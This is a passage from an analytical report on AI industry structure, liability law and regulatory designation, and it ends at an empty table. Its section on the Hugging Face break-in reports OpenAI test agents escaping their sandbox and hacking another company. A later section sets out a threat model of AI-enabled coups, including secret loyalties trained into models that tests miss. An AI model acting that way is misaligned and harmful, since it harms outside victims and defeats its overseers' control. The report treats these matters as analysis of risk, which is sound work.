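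A firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or uses a system that wasn't high-risk for a high-risk purpose. A hospital that used an ordinary chatbot to rank emergency patients would take on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would then have to cooperate and share information with the hospital, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A sentence in its terms of use may be enough to do that. Suppliers of parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs.

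Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or roughly 1,260 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Hardly any firm that adapts a model for its own customers comes close to that. The test is simple to apply, but it is a poor measure of danger, because someone can strip a model's safeguards for tens of dollars.

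### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does give the patient a claim. It covers products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's machine or in the cloud. The patient doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. She has to show that the product was defective, that she was harmed and that the defect caused the harm. Several of its rules bear directly on the problem of many hands:

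- The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, if the product's maker built it in or agreed to its inclusion.
- When several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect all of it from any one of them.
- A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as its manufacturer.
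- If the claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.
- No contract can exclude or limit liability to the injured person.

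A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the product around it, so the transcription firm could argue that the sepsis firm should never have relied on dictated notes. In most countries a manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. AI developers are likely to use this second defence because they often discover what a model does only after releasing it. It doesn't cover faults that a later update introduced or could have fixed.

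Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of private data. The sepsis firm therefore can't use it to recover the value of its lost contracts from the transcription firm. Whether it can recover that money depends on the terms of any contract between the two firms.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the largest developers of frontier models. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report. Illinois's law goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

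These laws apply to the firm that trained the model, regardless of who sells the product. They do little for the patient, because reports go to officials, and in California and New York only the attorney general can enforce the reporting and publication duties. The patient would have to sue under ordinary state negligence or product liability law.

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute what caused the harm and argue that somebody else was partly to blame. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had suggested that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal made the airline pay a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed.

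### One builder or four

Suppose the sepsis system is sold in both Europe and the United States. In one version, a single firm trained the general-purpose model, adapted it for transcription, and made the sepsis tool and the record platform. In the other, a different firm did each of these four jobs.

| | One firm | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act: the model** | The firm must document it for regulators, but no outside firm receives the information | The developer must inform the transcription firm, unless the open-licence exemption applies |
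| **AI Act: the system, once the duties apply** | The firm is the provider and holds every record | The sepsis firm is the provider and needs written agreements with its suppliers |
| **EU product liability** | The patient has one manufacturer to sue | She can sue the sepsis firm and the maker of any defective component |
| **Frontier laws in the three states** | They apply if the firm is large enough and its model is a frontier model | They reach the developer at most |

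In Europe, the involvement of several firms changes the patient's position less than it seems to. Suppose her damages are €1 million, the transcription firm was 70% to blame and the sepsis firm 30%, and the transcription firm has gone bankrupt. She can still collect the whole €1 million from the sepsis firm, which must then try to recover €700,000 from the bankrupt firm. If each firm owed only its own share, she would get €300,000. The directive therefore shifts the burden of dividing responsibility from the victim to the firms, which are better able to bear it. It also gives the sepsis firm a strong reason to question its suppliers closely before it signs with them.

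An integrated stack helps a claimant when the harm falls outside the directive, because she then has to prove fault and needs to know whose fault it was. Common ownership helps her much less where the law lets her sue any supplier and demand documents from it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July 2026, apparently because they expected to find the answers to the test there. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. Press reports also named Modal Labs, a cloud company, as a victim. Modal says that the agents used an environment belonging to one of its customers and that its own platform was never compromised, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

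Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, and that OpenAI's on-call staff decided the tests didn't need to stop.

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it was clear whose agents they were, because OpenAI had trained the models and had designed and run the test. This is the clearest benefit of having one firm in several roles. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, drew on those roles when it sued on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST holds OpenAI responsible as both developer and deployer of the AI, and that it cites section 1714.46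 to head off the argument that the agents acted alone. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its own rogue systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Even with a single defendant, the case is hard because California's computer crime law prohibits knowingly accessing a system without permission. Section 1714.46 removes an excuse, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The June alert supports this allegation, as does LASST's claim that OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July and resumed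 testing two days later. But staff who knew that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's network didn't necessarily know that the agents would attack another company. British law may have a similar gap. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the UK's hacking statute dates from 1990 and may not clearly cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases such a system.

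LASST also has to show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. That may be enough, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The suit asks only for court orders against further break-ins and legal fees. Hugging Face, which could claim damages, isn't a party.

The case would have been even harder if four firms had been involved. Suppose a developer had licensed the models to a security company, which ran the test in an environment that a third firm built and a fourth firm hosted on its cloud. The developer and the security company couldn't have blamed the agents, but they could have blamed each other or the firm that built the environment, and Hugging Face would have had to work out which of them to believe.

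### One defendant with all the records

OpenAI held almost all the evidence about why its agents acted as they did. Hugging Face's own logs showed more than 17,000 separate actions, but not the agents' reasoning or what OpenAI's staff had seen. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full records and to commit $100 million worth of compute to cyber defence. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also said that OpenAI should share far more so that others could learn from the incident.

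On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and the research nonprofit METR released an independent one. LASST's complaint draws heavily on both. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a report that included the embarrassing June alert, but a claimant who relies on a defendant's account can't know what the defendant left out.

Public authorities have more power to investigate. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and attorneys general in 14 other states told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including anything about earlier break-ins and any staff concerns about safeguards. They also demanded that it not retaliate against whistleblowers. On 24 August *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena. A government can make such demands of a firm of any structure,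 but dealing with one firm is simpler than dealing with four.

The usual argument for integration overlooks that a private claimant may be better off when the parts come from separate companies. A company that is sued then has a motive to prove that a supplier was at fault, and it has its own records and lawyers. The sepsis firm, facing the patient's claim, would want to expose the transcription update. In an integrated firm, the transcription and sepsis teams share an employer and lawyers, so the patient loses a potential ally. Separate companies don't guarantee the patient that help, since companies that depend on each other may prefer to settle quietly, but they make it more likely.

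Contract terms are a weaker argument against integration. Hopkins and colleagues warn that model providers can impose terms that disclaim responsibility and leave their customers to bear the losses. But a separate developer with few rivals can do this as easily as an integrated one, so the cause is horizontal concentration. Contracts also don't bind third parties. Hugging Face had not signed anything allowing OpenAI's agents to break in, and the EU directive protects injured people whatever a contract says.

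A developer's financial advantage over claimants is also largely independent of whether its stack is integrated. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI*, reported that Delangue told CNN that Hugging Face was "a tiny startup with like 200 people" and had neither the legal resources nor the will to sue. OpenAI could outspend a company of that size whether or not it made chips. But a defendant's wealth also helps claimants who win, because it can pay them.

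Integration can remove plaintiffs, though. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face wasn't acting. In the same month Nvidia, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing power, agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nothing public shows that this affected Hugging Face's decision, which Delangue had explained in July. But a company owned by a large supplier will think about the supplier's customers before suing one of them, and if OpenAI had owned Hugging Face, there would have been no lawsuit to consider.

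The problem of many hands also arises inside a single firm. Somebody designed the test, somebody switched off the filters, and somebody on call in June let it continue. This doesn't affect compensation, because the company answers for its employees, but it matters if the aim is to make the people who take such decisions more careful. The Florida Attorney General's Office had already sued OpenAI in June over other harms and sought to hold Altman personally liable. In late September, it asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

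The public learned of the break-in because the victim was a separate company that noticed it and said so. California's frontier law didn't require OpenAI to report it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Even the reports the law does require go to the state's emergency services office, not to the public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed that models escaped containment, and KQED notes that the other developers' silence doesn't mean it has never happened to them. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might never have found out.

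## What are the dangers of depending on a few integrated firms?

Depending on a few large AI firms creates two dangers, concentrated power and failures that affect many users at once. A remedy for one may do nothing about the other, because a powerful firm may never have a serious outage, and an obscure supplier with no power over anyone can cause a widespread one.

### Setting the terms

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the boom in AI applications hides an oligopoly, because most of these applications run on models, clouds and chips from a handful of firms. They expect those firms to charge more, favour their own products, copy their customers' ideas, buy up competitors and make it hard for customers to switch providers.

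Suppose a firm owns both a model and a writing assistant. The firm spends $3 a month per customer to run the model and charges rival assistants $8 to use it. Everything else an assistant needs costs $4, so a rival has to charge at least $12 to break even. The firm can sell its own assistant for $11 and still make $4, and no rival can match that price without losing money.

The firm may not want to undercut its rivals. It already earns $5 a month from each customer who uses a rival's assistant, and would earn only $4 by taking that customer at $11. Economists who doubt that integration harms competition rely on this point. But undercutting is profitable if the firm can raise its price to $14 once the rivals have gone, because it then makes $7 a month from each customer. It can also be profitable if a successful rival might stop buying the firm's model, as Cursor partly did when it adapted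 Kimi K2.5.

The firm also needs weak competition among models. If another developer sold an equally good model for $5, companies selling rival assistants would switch to it and could charge $9. Owning two layers therefore lets a firm squeeze out competitors only if one of the layers has few rivals.

An integrated firm can favour its own products without changing its prices. It can put a new model in its own assistant a month before competitors get it, or serve its own teams first when chips are scarce. A regulator would find this harder to prove than a price difference.

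Competition among models may not last. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), point out that the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. A model that costs $1 billion to train costs $100 per customer with 10 million customers and $10 with 100 million. The largest developer can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model, and it can use the same model to enter one market after another. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, with the leader's advantage growing until its rivals give up, and that the winner would then extend its control to the products built on its model. Their account of costs is convincing, but tipping remains a forecast. They called competition fierce when they wrote, and it still is, with several developers close together at the frontier and open-weight models a few months behind.

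Narechania and Sitaraman also expect economic power to become political power, because rich companies can lobby and fund campaigns, and companies that run chatbots influence what people read. They argue that governments that wait for the technology to settle give these companies time to entrench themselves. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman compares the risk to America's Gilded Age, when railway money corrupted politics. So far the industry's money has gone to opposing sides. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a campaign fund of more than $100 million to resist strict AI laws, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. A single dominant firm would not face this opposition from within its own industry.

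### A firm that needs no outside customers

Customers limit a developer's power because they test its models, complain about faults and can switch to a competitor. A developer that rents its computers needs revenue to pay for them, which usually means letting outsiders use its models. A firm with its own data centres and profitable products could instead keep its best model to itself and use it to improve its search engine, write its software and design its next model. Outsiders would see better products but couldn't examine the model behind them.

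Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use for safety reasons, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the companies should stop training new models. One proposal is to sell products for business, science or mathematics without giving customers direct access to the underlying model.

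Keeping a model internal reduces misuse by customers but doesn't prevent accidents. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees fear that executives will choose profit anyway.

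The proposal to sell only products would also make both companies more integrated. Makers of legal assistants such as Harvey would lose access to the best model and might have to compete with an assistant that uses it. The developer's lead would also be harder to measure, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this secrecy would make restraint between rivals less likely. California's frontier law reduces this secrecy somewhat by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't see the summaries.

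### Could a small group seize control?

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the most extreme use of this power, a coup. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader wouldn't need their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues think that heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen in an established democracy.

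Their argument needs roughly five things to be true:

1. AI systems surpass the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. A small group has such systems and nobody else has comparable ones.
3. The systems obey that group even when its orders are illegal. A leader could openly replace officials with AI built to be loyal to him, or somebody could train in a secret loyalty that tests don't reveal.
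4. The systems control real force, because the military has put them in charge of weapons and networks or because they can break in.
5. Courts, soldiers, rival companies and other countries fail to react in time.

The second condition doesn't hold today, since several developers have similar models, but it could if AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive. The third condition is more plausible than it sounds, because a secret loyalty could work much like the name that made Clarke and colleagues' small model answer in German. The fourth depends largely on what governments choose to buy.

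Integration and concentration affect different steps. A developer with its own data centres could run thousands of copies of its best model without any supplier noticing, whereas a separate cloud company would see the heavy use. Having several strong developers matters more because it removes the exclusive access that the second step requires. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, auditing them for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical government systems from several independent suppliers.

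A coup that relies on AI might come from the government itself. Giving officials more control over AI companies would guard against a coup by a chief executive, but it could help a head of state who wanted to seize power. Anyone who used AI to stage a coup would also be giving enormous power to systems that might not stay obedient.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over who decides what a military AI may do. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 it told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

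On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. According to an August ruling by the federal court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

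Hegseth's ban shows how exposed a modular developer can be. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US military, so the ban, read literally, would have stopped them from renting Anthropic the computers that run Claude. In the same position, Google could have kept running its models on its own computers, although it would have had more government business to lose. The court held that Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a boycott. It also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism.

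Anthropic had much less power over the Pentagon than officials suggested. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The Northern District of California court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't do this. Once Claude is installed on a military system, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or read what users ask it. Anthropic's two restrictions on Claude's use existed only as contract terms.

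Anthropic's leverage came mainly from the time it took to replace Claude. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the change. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete, but in late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate substitute. Meanwhile, even as the government punished Anthropic, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to press reports cited by the California court.

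The dispute is a rare case of an AI supplier refusing a customer on principle, which is what AI Impacts hoped separate suppliers would do. The military still got AI on its own terms. OpenAI agreed to a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and by the end of August ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on the department's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military had asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Michael concluded that the military shouldn't leave its rules in the hands of one provider. Having several suppliers makes a government less dependent on each, but it also makes each supplier's refusal easier to ignore.

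The courts disagree about the government's case. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate order excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). One judge in the majority had called AI a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The California court used the same idea against the government, reasoning that a risk common to all such models is no reason to single out Anthropic's.

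On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

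The government has a good argument that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military fights. It could have acted on that argument by choosing another supplier, as the California court said it was free to do. Threatening a supplier's business with its other customers goes much further, and other developers will remember it the next time an official asks them to drop a safeguard.

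### When one fault reaches everyone

On 20 October 2025 two automated programs in Amazon's cloud interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Amazon restored the address within about three hours, but other services that relied on the database took most of the day to recover. The outage disrupted Snapchat, the messaging app Signal, the AI search engine Perplexity and Lloyds Bank, which have little in common except that they or their suppliers relied on the same Amazon region.

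When many firms depend on the same AI model, their failures can happen together without becoming more common. Suppose 100 banks use AI to detect fraud, and each bank's system has a 1% chance of failing badly in any month. If the banks use unrelated systems, about one fails each month, and the chance that ten or more fail together is below one in ten million. If they all use the same model, all 100 fail at once, on average about once every eight years. The average number of failures and each bank's own risk are the same in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would miss the difference. When all the systems fail together, customers can't move their money to a bank that still works.

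A government order can interrupt access to a model just as a technical fault can. Within about a week of Trump's order in February, the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had cut off Claude or begun to, although nothing was wrong with the model. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause work that used it.

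Buying from two suppliers helps only if they don't depend on the same thing. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Two such services that fail independently would be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. If both rely on a third company that is down for two hours a year, they will be down together for at least two hours.

On 18 November 2025, many people lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at the same time because both services used Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up internet traffic. One of Cloudflare's configuration files had grown too large, and the software that read it crashed. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading independent developers, are rivals and neither owns Cloudflare, but a customer who had paid for both services as a precaution could have lost access to both.

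A modular market can be as uniform as an integrated one if everybody buys the same part. Integration may even add variety. Most developers use Nvidia's chips, so a serious flaw in Nvidia's software could affect many of them, but Google's models, which run on its own TPUs, would probably be unaffected. However, a fault in Google's cloud could take down Google's models and applications along with those of its customers. A supervisor couldn't tell which of these risks is larger by counting owners and would have to trace what each product relies on, including its suppliers' suppliers.

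### Different models, same mistakes

Even models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so they can fail together without sharing a supplier. Kim and colleagues had models screen résumés, a task in which a shared mistake could lead many employers to reject the same applicant.

The damage to a user who consults several models can be worked out from the correlation between their errors. If *k* forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent forecasts:

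k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from different developers. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones. Three human forecasters, whose errors are much less correlated, are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters. Adding more models hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1.3 at a correlation of 0.77.

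These figures come from forecasting questions, and models may differ more on other tasks. But if more accurate models keep sharing more errors, breaking up a dominant developer might produce several firms whose models make much the same mistakes. A bank that wanted an independent second opinion might then do better to ask a person or use a simpler system.

### The case for a few large firms

Large firms can afford better security. A $200 million annual security programme takes 0.2% of revenue at a firm with $100 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $2 billion. Small companies that ran their own servers instead of renting from Amazon would probably have more outages in total, though not all at the same time. When a shared model has a flaw, its developer can correct it for all its users at once.

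This is mostly an argument for size, though, because a large company that owned only a cloud business could spread its security costs just as well as one that also made models. Size also increases the damage a breach can do, since a thief who breaks into the largest cloud company may reach thousands of customers. And a firm that can pay for safety work won't necessarily do it. Integrated developers' safety records are no better than other developers' on the few measures available.

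The other defence of concentration is that a few famous firms are easier to hold to account. Officials know where to send a subpoena, and journalists and staff watch what the firms do. Fifteen attorneys general could write to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in because there was one obvious company to write to. A hundred small developers would be much harder to watch, especially if some published their weights.

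A firm that is easy to find is also easy to coerce, as Anthropic discovered. But a government may struggle to punish a firm it depends on, because fines and court orders work best when officials can credibly threaten to do without the company. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules that apply before harm occurs, such as duties to serve rivals on equal terms. They suggest that even familiar problems such as bias and loss of privacy may come partly from market structure, since users who can't leave have little power to demand better.

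### What a downturn could do

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI crash like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In an earlier essay, summarised by PYMNTS, he argued that large technology firms use openness to grow and then close their systems. Meta's switch from open models to a closed one fits this pattern.

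American railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and construction spending peaked at nearly 5% of national income in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026). A financial panic followed in 1873. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track by the early 1900s. The parallel with AI is loose, because this consolidation took about thirty years and more than one crash.

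Cen and colleagues treat capital as its own layer of the AI stack, and integrated and independent firms differ most at this layer. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can pay for data centres out of profits from other businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise much of their money from investors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, adds that cloud companies profit from other developers' growing need for compute and can absorb losses in the meantime.

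Anthropic has made $276 billion of cloud commitments to companies that are also its rivals, two of which already hold large stakes in it. If its revenue collapsed, those companies could accept shares or technology in place of payment. Anthropic, the most modular of the large developers, could then become part of an integrated one without anyone having planned it. The authorities that review mergers might have to choose between allowing that and letting Anthropic go bankrupt.

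A crash could also help newcomers by making data centres and chips cheap, but chips lose value much faster than railway tracks did, and the firms with the most cash would be best placed to buy them. Published model weights would still be usable after their developer failed. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could survive a bust as assets for others to build on, if regulators support them.

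## Should dominant AI firms be designated for special supervision?

Most laws apply the same rules to every firm that does the same thing. Under designation, a regulator names firms that are very large, or on which many others depend, and gives them extra duties. The test can be a numerical threshold, such as a number of monthly users, or a judgement about the particular firm. Many laws combine the two. The regulator presumes that a firm above the threshold qualifies but lets it argue otherwise, and it can also name a firm below the threshold.

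Several regimes already apply to AI firms, and bank supervision offers a model for others.

| Regime | Test | Main duties | Supervisor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Turnover or market value, plus users | Open systems to rivals, don't favour own services | European Commission | Fair competition |
| UK strategic market status | Turnover, plus entrenched market power | Rules written for each firm | Competition and Markets Authority | Fair competition |
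| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms' dependence on a supplier | Accept inspections, answer recommendations | The EU's three financial authorities | Keep finance running |
| UK critical third parties | Disruption could threaten the financial system | Test resilience, report incidents | Bank of England and financial regulators | Keep finance running |
| Systemically important banks | A score based on world market shares | Hold more capital, plan for failure | National bank supervisors | Stop one failure from spreading |
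| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Safety and rights |
| US state frontier laws | Frontier model, plus revenue above $500 million | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents | State officials | Safety |

### How the tests work

The DMA calls a designated firm a gatekeeper. The European Commission presumes that a firm is one if it meets a financial test and a user test. Its EU turnover must have been at least €7.5 billion in each of the past three years, or its average market value must have been at least €75 billion in the past year. It must also run a service that has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the past three years. The service must be one of ten listed kinds, including search engines, operating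 systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants.

A firm can contest the presumption. In February 2026 the Commission decided not to designate Apple Ads and Apple Maps, in part because few people in the EU use Apple Maps, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. By April it had named seven gatekeepers for 23 services, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules, or up to 20% for doing so repeatedly.

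Britain relies more on judgement. To be designated, a firm needs turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, but the Competition and Markets Authority must also find that it has substantial, entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. In October 2025 the authority designated Google for search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. The search designation covers the AI answers in Google's results but not the Gemini app.

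Financial supervisors consider how much banks depend on a supplier, because many banks could fail together if a shared supplier did. Under DORA, EU supervisors assess how many financial firms rely on a technology supplier for important work and how easily those firms could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain's Treasury can designate a supplier if its disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not yet designating any suppliers and urged the government to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026.

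Bank regulators calculate each bank's share of the world total in five categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard it would be to replace, complexity and cross-border business. They average the shares and express the result in hundredths of a percent. A score of 130, or 1.3%, puts a bank on the list. A bank with 2% in every category scores 200 and must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, which is $10 billion if those assets are $1 trillion. The extra requirement rises with the score, up to 3.5%.

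The EU AI Act applies its systemic-risk test to the model instead of the firm. The Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At 34% utilisation, about 3,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that in 90 days, which would cost about $20 million at an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which would cost roughly $200 million on the same assumptions, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same revenue figure. California also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large group can face the heaviest duties when an identical independent one doesn't.

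### The cloud and AI inquiries

Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, AWS and Azure, don't meet the DMA's numerical thresholds. The Commission can still use its judgement to designate them, and in June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that it should. According to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), customers find it costly to leave either service, and AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when they choose a cloud. AWS and Azure also seem to keep much of the extra demand from AI within their own ecosystems. Vertical integration is one of the factors the Commission weighs in such cases.

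In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the final decision was in draft. The Commission still had not named either service on 6 December, although *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources had told Reuters it would. Once it does, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply.

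Microsoft objects that the inquiry overlooks the growth of Google Cloud and Gemini, according to the news site Digital Pakistan. Microsoft has an obvious interest in seeing a rival regulated too, but its complaint is fair. If the Commission goes ahead, Google, the most integrated of the three companies, will be the only one without gatekeeper duties for its cloud. The Commission chose the two largest clouds in Europe, so it is responding mostly to concentration within the cloud layer, not to ownership across layers.

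AI developers are harder to fit into the DMA, because it doesn't list generative AI as a kind of service. The closest category is the virtual assistant, which legislators defined with devices such as Amazon's Alexa in mind. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by the competition law firm Hausfeld, describes the argument that ChatGPT and Claude fall outside this category because they mainly answer questions rather than give access to other services or control devices. That argument gets weaker as chatbots become able to send emails and book taxis. In its *DMA Review*, published in April 2026, the European Commission decided against changing the law but said it would consider designating some AI services as virtual assistants.

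ChatGPT has meanwhile come under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with harm from online services. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), which is above the threshold of 45 million that the DMA also uses. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). It will then have to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to society and pay for independent audits, but it will have no duty to open ChatGPT to rivals.

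### Google and Anthropic under each test

The regimes treat Google, the most integrated of the large developers, very differently from Anthropic, the most modular.

| Regime | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
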